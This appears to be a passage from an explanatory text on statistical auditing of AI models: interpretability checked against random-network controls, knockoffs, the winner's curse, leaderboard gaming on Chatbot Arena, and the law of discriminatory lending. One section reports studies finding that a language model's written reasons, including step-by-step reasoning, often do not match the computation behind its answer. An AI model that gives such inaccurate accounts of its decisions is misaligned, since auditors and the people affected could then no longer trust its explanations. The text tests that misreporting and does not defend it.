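A well-known brain imaging study demonstrates the same problem. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis divides the scan into small blocks, called *voxels*, and tests whether the signal in each one changes while a photograph is shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels share noise.

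No voxel was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%. The journal version, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that about a quarter of the relevant brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use such a correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. Its equivalent of the salmon is a *randomly initialized* network, which has random weights and has learned nothing. The paper cites studies in which five kinds of method produced plausible explanations of such networks. These methods include maps of which parts of an input matter, sparse autoencoders, searches for the "circuit" of components behind a behaviour, and *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a label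 from activations.

In the paper's demonstration, a randomized version of the language model BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summaries of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. According to the paper, a multiple-comparison correction should remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon. But some other false explanations in the paper are too strong for a correction to remove.

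### Using random networks as a control

In the paper's larger experiment, which used 1,000 sentences, probes fitted to each layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing. However, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly initialized copies tested the same way.

A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about which words were in it, so a sentence with "awful" produces different activations from one with "superb". A probe can learn to classify sentiment from that difference, even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment. The result was therefore not due to chance, and testing more sentences would only make it more statistically significant.

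Trained models do outperform their random copies in some tests. Probes predicted each word's part of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In another language model, probes could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names, before any layer had processed them. This prediction got slightly better through the trained layers and worse through random ones, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers.

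To turn the comparison into a test, the auditor runs the same method on B random networks and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1} .$$

With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are just enough to get below 0.05. The score has to come from the whole search, so if the developer picked the best of 32,768 features in the trained network, the auditor should also pick the best feature in each random network and compare their scores. Testing each feature separately with a Bonferroni correction would require more than 655,000 random networks.

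In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each sampled feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with fresh noise every time the word occurred, scores fell to about chance.

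One feature from a random network was most active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". An auditor who saw only the description might think the feature represents an abstract concept of ownership.

Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to more varied words. The average description score did not reflect this difference. The paper does not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

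Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the directions d_j at random values, in another they fixed the encoder at random values, and in a third they required each direction to stay close to its random starting point. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model using features, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. The third version is a weaker control than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a learned component three quarters as large as the random one.

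Another test of autoencoders used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth found 43%. A developer therefore can't use good reconstruction as evidence that the features an autoencoder finds are the ones the model uses.

### When several explanations fit equally well

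*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated target, a margin of error and a comparison with alternatives. An explanation e is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone set a certain activation to zero. Its error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right] ,$$

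where μ describes which questions matter and how often they come up, q(network) is the true answer to question q, S_e(q) is the explanation's answer, and D measures how far apart the two are. The developer should state the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. A developer could still choose these so that a favoured explanation wins, but disclosure lets an auditor see that, for example, only three candidates were in the running.

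Even with unlimited data, several explanations may share the lowest error. A small example from the paper can be adapted to the lender. Suppose the model copies the fact that an applicant has many phone contracts into two internal components, A and B, and refuses the applicant if either is active. To test whether A explains the refusals, an analyst switches off everything except A. The model behaves exactly as before, so A passes. B passes the same test, and so do A and B together. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between A and B, because they are equally simple.

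Better questions can separate the candidate explanations. If the analyst forces A off for an applicant with many contracts, the model still refuses because of B, so the explanation that only A matters is wrong. If the analyst forces A on for an applicant with few contracts, the model refuses, so the explanation that only B matters is also wrong. Only "A and B" predicts both results. Where no available test separates the candidates, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A multiple-comparison correction would not help here because none of the results is due to chance.

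### How knockoffs work

Controlling the false discovery rate among thousands of correlated features requires an idea of how well a useless feature would do. *Knockoffs* provide one by giving every feature a decoy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, that help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The method has five steps:

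1. Build a decoy for each feature. The decoys have the same correlations with each other as the real features have, and each decoy has the same correlation with every *other* real feature as its original does. The analyst builds them without using the labels, so they add no information about the label to what the real features already provide.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the real features and the decoys together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a lasso penalty.
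3. Calculate W_j, the absolute size of feature j's coefficient minus the absolute size of its decoy's. A positive value means that the real feature won.
4. Choose the target false discovery rate q, and find the smallest margin t, among the observed sizes of W, that satisfies the condition below. Call it τ.
5. Select every feature with W_j ≥ τ.

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q$$

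If a feature adds nothing, swapping it with its decoy makes no difference, so the decoy is as likely to win as the feature. The number of decoys that win by at least t therefore estimates how many useless features win by at least t. The condition adds one to this estimate and divides the result by the number of features the analyst would select.

Suppose 15 features and no decoys win by at least 0.3. The ratio is 1/15, or about 7%. At a margin of 0.2, 24 features and one decoy win, and the ratio is 2/24, or about 8%. At 0.1, 30 features and three decoys win, and the ratio is 4/30, or about 13%. If these are the only possible margins and the target is 10%, the threshold is 0.2 and the analyst selects 24 features.

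Because of the added one, a 10% target yields either no features or at least ten. A developer can't use this method alone to defend one particular feature, such as "unstable contact details".

Enkhbayar's autoencoder had 32,768 features. Estimating all their correlations would have required more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activity and used 4,096 sentences. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys won by at least that margin.

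### What the 129 features show

Enkhbayar's 10% guarantee limits the *average* share of false selections over many repetitions of the study, and the share among these 129 features could be 3% or 25%. It therefore doesn't support the claim Enkhbayar says researchers can make, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The decoys are also partly random, so a second set could yield different features from the same sentences, and the study reports only one random seed.

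The paper also concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious. But a feature can also go unselected because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. If two features both track sentiment by responding to "awful", neither adds much once the other is in the model. The paper's own figures are evidence that some of the 383 unselected features are useful. If all of them were noise, their W values should average zero or slightly less, since selection removed only the highest ones. Their average is 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero. The study does not establish what the other 32,256 features do.

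The guarantee depends on decoys that imitate the real features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but sparse features aren't normally distributed. One of the top selected features was zero on 95% of inputs, while a normally distributed decoy is almost never exactly zero. The regression could then treat a useless feature and its decoy differently, and the decoys that win would no longer give a reliable count of false selections. Enkhbayar writes in one place that the guarantee requires no assumption of normality, and in another that it relies on a normal approximation.

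As further support, the paper reports that the regression classified 77.4% of the sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, but these are the same sentences it was fitted to. The paper says the regression used all 512 features and their decoys. An ordinary least-squares fit to 1,024 columns of noise would classify about 72% of 4,096 sentences correctly, though the lasso penalty would lower that figure. Testing on held-out sentences would have been fairer.

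Knockoffs also protect only against selecting features that predict the label by chance. A network with random weights still preserves information about which words a sentence contains, so its features could also score higher than their knockoffs. Enkhbayar would have to run the same procedure on randomized copies of Pythia before claiming that training produced the 129 features. Enkhbayar also acknowledges that a feature that predicts the label may not affect what the model does.

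### Changing the feature

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that an internal quantity can predict a model's output perfectly without affecting it. In one example, two quantities always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second, so changing the first does nothing. An analyst who only observes the model can't discover this, because the two quantities never differ.

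Guo and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a specified change directly. If H is the model's activations, F(H) is the output of interest and Δ(H) is the change, the average effect of a small change is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H) \right] .$$

The *gradient* ∇F(H) measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. Anyone with full access to the model can calculate it with one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation that training uses.

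Guo and colleagues compared this gradient measure with a probe on four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases where its likelihood changed, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe could score below 50% because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong. It read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for the many features that were active only at earlier positions.

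In one example, a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this, but switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues disclose that they chose this example using a rule they wrote after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

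The gradient accurately predicts the effects of small changes only. Pushing features to five times their highest observed activity usually produced an effect that differed from the prediction by more than half. An auditor who cares about a large change should make that change and measure the result.

A strong association in held-out data is enough if a lender only wants to use a feature to flag certain applications, but the claim that the model refuses people *because* of the feature needs to be tested with an intervention. Guo and colleagues point out that methods such as Enkhbayar's, which control the error rate of a selection, do not test that claim.

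If the developer tried many features and reported the one with the largest effect, an auditor should repeat the intervention on new prompts. If switching off a feature changes nothing, a second component may have taken over, as B did for A. If it does change something, the auditor should check that the effect is larger than that of equally large changes in random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues could edit facts about as well with partly random autoencoders as with fully trained ones. Even then, the test shows only that this direction affects refusals, not that "unstable contact details" is the right name for it.

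### Reasons that a model states in words

A language model can also produce a written explanation of its decision. If the lender's model refuses an applicant and writes that the reason was frequent changes of phone provider, that explanation is a hypothesis about what caused the decision. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies that found such explanations, including the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, often do not match the computation behind the answer. Many plausible explanations fit the same decision, so the fact that one is convincing is weak evidence that it is correct.

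An auditor can test the stated reason without access to the model's internals. Suppose she collects 200 refusals in which the model blamed phone contracts. She resubmits each application in three versions:

| Version of the application | Refusals that become approvals |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 (12%) |
| Number of phone contracts reduced to one | 30 (15%) |
| Different postcode | 90 (45%) |

The unchanged version is necessary because many language models give different answers to the same input. In these invented results, reducing the phone contracts, which the model's explanation includes, raises approvals by only 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 10. Changing the postcode, which the explanation omits, has a much larger effect, raising approvals by 33 points.

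The explanation could still be true despite the small effect of phone contracts. The model might refuse anyone who has either many contracts or a low income, and some applicants have both. Changing only one of these wouldn't reverse their refusals, so the auditor should also change both together.

The lender can search too, by asking the model for an explanation repeatedly and keeping the one that sounds most acceptable. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of citing only lawful reasons, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers will do so. An auditor should therefore ask for every explanation the model gave for a decision, along with the prompts.

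## Why the best of many models looks better than it is

A developer can search over models as well as explanations, by retraining a system many times and reporting the best test score. Choosing the model with the best score is usually sensible, but that score will on average overstate how good the model is, because luck on the test helps a model come top. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value the most.

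### Calculating the winner's curse

Suppose a lender trains ten models, each right 80% of the time, and tests each on its own random sample of 400 past applications. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 percentage points.

If the noise is normally distributed, the best of n scores is less than x standard errors above the truth only when all n of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

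$$a_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx ,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. For ten models a_n is 1.54, so the lender should expect a best score of 80 + 1.54 × 2, or about 83.1%.

| Equally good models tried | Bias in standard errors (a_n) | Expected best score, 400 cases each | Expected best score, 10,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1% | 80.2% |
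| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 85.5% | 81.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 86.5% | 81.3% |

The bias in the best model's score grows slowly with the number of models, only about doubling when that number goes from ten to 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so using four times as many cases halves it.

Most developers test all their models on the same cases. An easy sample then raises every score together, and luck that the models share can't help one of them beat another. If the scores have correlation ρ and standard error σ, the bias is

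$$a_n\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho} .$$

If the ten scores have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, the expected best score falls from 83.1% to 81.5%. The shared luck still makes the best score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Real differences between models also reduce the bias, because the winner then partly deserves to win. If true accuracy varies between models with standard deviation τ and the noise is independent, the luck in the best score averages

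$$a_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} .$$

When σ and τ are both 2 points, the best of ten models has an expected score of 84.4% and an expected true accuracy of 82.2%.

The curse also affects public leaderboards where nobody has hidden anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is about 0.9 points too high, or 1.1 to 1.2 points in their robustness checks. They could not clearly separate the top 13 entries. If those 13 were equally good and their noise was independent, the bias would be about 3 points. The estimated bias is smaller because entries tend to solve the same tasks and are probably not all equally good. Even so, seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14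 benchmarks, the estimated bias ranged from 0.09 points on one with 988 tasks to 3.9 points on one with 50.

### D-hacking

When a model is chosen for having the smallest disparity, the curse makes it look fairer than it is. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, or *d-hacking*, by analogy with p-hacking. It doesn't require bad intentions, since a lender may have legal reasons to search for a fairer model.

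They used 2,754 mortgage records from the Boston area and 1,000 German credit records. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. On every split they trained four common types of model with software that tries to equalize the rate of favourable predictions for men and women. The table gives the remaining gap between the two rates, in percentage points. The "best split" is the one on which logistic regression had its smallest gap.

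| Model type | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, best split for logistic regression | German credit, average of ten splits | German credit, best split for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On both datasets, logistic regression had the largest average gap, yet on its best split it looked like the fairest of the four. For mortgages, its accuracy on that split was 92.6%, close to its average of 92.3%, so checking the accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Black and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks. The network with the largest average gap on the mortgage data, 10.8 points, had a gap of 0.7 points on its best split.

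The experiment shows that a developer could make the worst model look good by choosing the split. It doesn't measure how often a single split would mislead a developer, because Black and colleagues picked the split that favored the worst model. The mortgage result is more convincing because an average gap of 20 points is about twice as large as the others. The German averages are too close together to rank the models.

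The German test sets also had only 200 people each. Suppose 60 of them are women and a fair model approves men and women at the same underlying rate of 80%. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5 points, and the smallest gap in ten independent tests would be about 0.7 points. The gaps don't average out to zero because the measure ignores their direction. Averaging over splits can therefore make a fair model look unfair, unless the developer records which group had the higher approval rate in each split.

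Black and colleagues also trained and tested a set of models on mortgages in Suffolk County, which contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural part of the area. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk, 1.0 points, but its gap rose to 5.9 in the rural area. The support vector machine's gap rose from 1.1 to 2.7, and logistic regression's from 8.7 to 30.6. The Suffolk accuracies are all multiples of 1/127, so the test set probably had only 127 applications, far too few to tell a gap of 1.0 from one of 1.1. In a second test, the fairest of four income-prediction models in California was third in Tennessee.

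All eight gaps grew after the move, including those of models that nobody would have selected, so the winner's curse can't be the main cause. More test data from before the move would not have revealed the problem, as with the lender that moves into a new region.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

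*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could test many unreleased variants on the site, keep the results private and publish only the best model. The researchers collected about 5,900 contests between January and March 2025, in which they asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Using the answers, which are not always reliable, they attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. The conference version says that a provider with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

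By Singh and colleagues' formula, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. If a company tested 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best would therefore score about 13 points too high on average.

Their simulation produced much larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. A summary puts the gain in the best score at about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and an appendix put it at about 50 points for 20. The operators of the site, now called Arena, objected that the original plot used an arbitrary spread between variants. The result does depend on that spread. For the best of ten to be 100 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, ten times the noise after 3,000 votes.

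Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points with an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact formula gives about 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree about the gain from luck, but they disagree about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues consider 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and describe the resulting gain of about 56 points as bias. The exact formula gives a gain of about 47 points, of which only about 4 are luck and the other 43 are real, because the company has found a better variant.

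Those 43 points are no reason to doubt the published score of the model that the company releases, but they are a problem if people read the leaderboard as a ranking of how good companies are at building models. A company that picks from 50 variants has an advantage over one that submits a single model. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, and a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one. Arena replies that any company may test several variants and that finding the best one is what a benchmark is for.

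Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Arena answered that the identical copies' confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. If those are 95% intervals, keeping the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is probably partly real. One pair of each kind is too few to estimate the typical gain.

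Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published under the site's earlier name, reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and get the results privately.

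The main change is that Arena now marks the score of a model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. Arena has done this since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The policy doesn't specify the number of votes required. In its earlier reply, Arena had proposed 2,000, but only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel.

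Fresh votes reduce the bias, but slowly if the old votes still count towards the score. After 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the original bias remains. New votes also can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to the site's typical prompts. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate against another model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena prompts, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena points out that an AI judge, rather than human voters, scored the test built from its prompts.

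### Correcting the winner's score

As with a single feature, the simplest correction is to test the winning model once on fresh data. This is enough if the developer is honest and the new test is large enough and comes from the right population. But a dishonest developer can run five fresh tests and report only the best result, which brings back a bias of 1.16 standard errors, so someone else has to hold the test data.

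The auditor must also check that the tested model is the one people will use. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Under the current policy, if a company gets a score before release and then releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

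Black and colleagues recommend testing fairness over several splits, with confidence intervals, as developers already do for accuracy. The average and spread would have exposed logistic regression on the mortgage data. But the average and spread describe a training method, and the lender will use one model, which may be fairer or less fair than the average. A dishonest developer can also draw new sets of ten splits until the average looks good. This is harder than finding one lucky split, and an auditor can prevent it by choosing the splits.

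If no fresh data exist, an auditor can shrink the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates, as in the multilevel model for the eight schools. The shrunk estimate is

$$\text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\big(\text{best score} - \text{average}\big) .$$

The scores of the lender's ten equally good models vary about as much as they would from noise alone. The estimate of τ is therefore close to zero, and the formula lowers 83.1% to about 80%.

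A dishonest developer can defeat this by choosing which candidates to disclose. If the lender reveals only its top three, which average about 82.1%, the estimate can't fall below that. Adding bad models works even better. If the lender includes ten models that are right only 60% of the time, the candidates seem to differ greatly in quality, so the formula lowers the winner's score only to about 82.5%.

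Xu and colleagues' correction is harder to fool with bad models. On SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on this draw exceeds the same entry's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a smaller set of tasks has more noise, and subtract the result from the top score.

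The draws are smaller than the full test because, with 500 tasks per draw, the method would treat small chance gaps between entries as real and underestimate how easily another entry could have won. Bad models never win a draw, so adding them changes nothing. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the winner on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

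This method needs every candidate's result on every task. Xu and colleagues say it doesn't cover selective reporting, so a developer who hides candidates that nearly won will still get too small a correction. The method can also overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

Disclosing the number of models tried is easier. An auditor who knows that number and the size of the test can subtract a_n standard errors from the best score. This usually subtracts too much, because it assumes that the noise is independent and the models are equally good. Black and colleagues suggest requiring developers to record the analyses they ran before choosing a model, and to register their fairness tests in advance. Both measures help honest developers avoid fooling themselves, but a dishonest developer can leave models out of the record.

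A lender gains little from that lie when the test is large. A lender that tried 1,000 models and admits to ten hides a bias of 1.7 standard errors, which is 3.4 points with 400 test cases but only 0.7 with 10,000. The auditor could even ignore the lender's figure and assume a million models, which would make the correction about 4.9 standard errors, or 2 points with 10,000 cases. This limit applies only if the lender chose among finished models. A lender that uses each test result to design the next model can gradually fit the test cases themselves, which can inflate the score by much more than expected from the number of models.

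## How much searching for a less discriminatory model is enough

When a lender picks the model with the best fairness score from many candidates, that score overstates how fair the model is. But the lender may need such a search to defend itself under US discrimination law. If its model refuses more people in one group than in another, the lender can be liable for not using an equally good model with a smaller gap. Its justification is then that no such model was available, and an auditor has to judge whether it searched hard enough.

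### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a characteristic such as race, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking policy harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe a disparate-impact case as having three steps:

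1. The plaintiff shows that a policy produces a disparity, for example that a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, for example that its credit model predicts default reasonably well.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a *less discriminatory alternative*, a policy that would serve the same need with less disparity.

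Courts have said little about the third step in lending cases because they rarely reach it, and regulators' enforcement actions usually settle first, according to Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Official guidance on cost has also changed. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, note that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost does not by itself rule out an alternative.

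### The argument for a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one that performs equally well almost always exists. Their reason is *model multiplicity*, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but differ in other respects, such as fairness. They therefore reject the common assumption that each prediction problem has one best model, so that any reduction in disparity must reduce accuracy.

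A developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find a less discriminatory model. A rejected applicant is even less likely to, because she has neither the lender's data nor the money to train thousands of models. Black and colleagues therefore want the developer to have a duty to search. Under their proposal, a defendant would have to show at the second step that it searched reasonably before using the model. They wrote that no court had yet addressed whether such a duty exists.

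The obvious objection is that the search could go on for ever. If a fairer model almost always exists, a lender that has trained 1,000 models can't rule out that the next one would be fairer. Hays and colleagues quote a complaint in a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed".

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Federal agencies have been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, directs them to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

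The change is largest in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all types of credit, and from 1977 its implementing regulation referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that wording and declared that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, effective July 21. The CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims.

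An agency's reading of the Act does not bind the courts, and lower courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn parts of the rule, including this one (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule.

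The Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. In January 2026, HUD proposed rescinding its own rules on such claims (Federal Register, 2026), which would leave the question to the courts (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). Mortgage lenders therefore still face claims that a credit card company may escape (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

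In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. Workers must first complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission but can then sue on their own. Many state laws also remain in force. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on lending, housing and employment in September 2026 and promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections.

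### A rule for when to stop

Hays and colleagues answer the objection about endless searching with a stopping rule. The lender fixes a random training procedure in advance, for example one that uses a new random seed and a new split of the data each time. It discards any model that isn't accurate enough for its business, and keeps track of the one with the smallest disparity so far. If that disparity is u and the next model's is Q, the expected gain from training one more model is

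$$P(Q < u) \times \mathbb{E}[\,u - Q \mid Q < u\,] ,$$

which is the chance of beating the current best times the average size of the improvement when that happens. The lender stops once this gain is worth less than the cost of training another model.

The lender knows neither number, so it uses an upper limit for each. Disparity can't fall below zero, so an improvement can't be larger than u. For the chance of an improvement after t models, Hays and colleagues prove that the limit

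$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

holds throughout the search with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof amounts to a betting game. Let V be the unknown share of the procedure's possible models that would beat the current best.

1. Choose a share θ. Before each training run, a gambler bets that the new model will not be among the fairest θ of all the models the procedure could produce. The bet succeeds with probability 1 − θ, so at fair odds a success multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − θ), and a failure loses all of it.
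2. A gambler who starts with $1 has (1 − θ)^(−t) dollars after t successes. If θ is smaller than V, every bet so far has succeeded, because no model has been that good.
3. Now spread the dollar evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. After t models, the total is ((1 − V)^(−(t−1)) − 1)/(t − 1) dollars.
4. In a fair game, the chance that $1 ever grows to $(1/α) is at most α. With α = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.
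5. If V were above the limit, the gambler would have more than $(1/α). So the chance that V ever exceeds the limit is at most α.

The limit holds at every point in the search, so the lender can check after each model and stop at any time. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval, as in Mayo's example of an experimenter who collects data until the interval excludes zero.

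The table uses α = 5% and assumes that the best model so far has a disparity of 5 percentage points. The last column also assumes that, among models fairer than that one, much fairer models are no more common than slightly fairer ones. This halves the largest possible average improvement.

| Models trained | Chance that the next one is fairer, at most | Expected gain, at most | Expected gain with the extra assumption, at most |
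|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 61 | 11% | 0.56 points | 0.28 points |
| 101 | 7% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |
| 1,001 | 1% | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |

These limits are cautious. Before training starts, each of 62 models is equally likely to be the fairest, so on average the 62nd has a 1.6% chance of beating the first 61. The limit is 11% because it must also hold for a lender whose first 61 models were unusually bad, and for one that chose its stopping point after seeing the results. A lender that committed in advance to training exactly 61 models could use a limit of 4.8%.

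When to stop depends on how much the lender values fairness, which the formula doesn't determine. Suppose each model costs $200 to train. A lender that values a one-point reduction in disparity at $1,000 should continue until the expected gain from another model is below 0.2 points, which takes about 205 models if the best disparity stays at 5 points. A lender that values a point at $100 can stop after 12. Hays and colleagues take this value as given, but note that an outsider can work backwards to it from the decision to stop. The lender that stopped after 12 models may have given up an expected gain of as much as 1.9 points to save $200.

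### Tests on credit, employment and housing data

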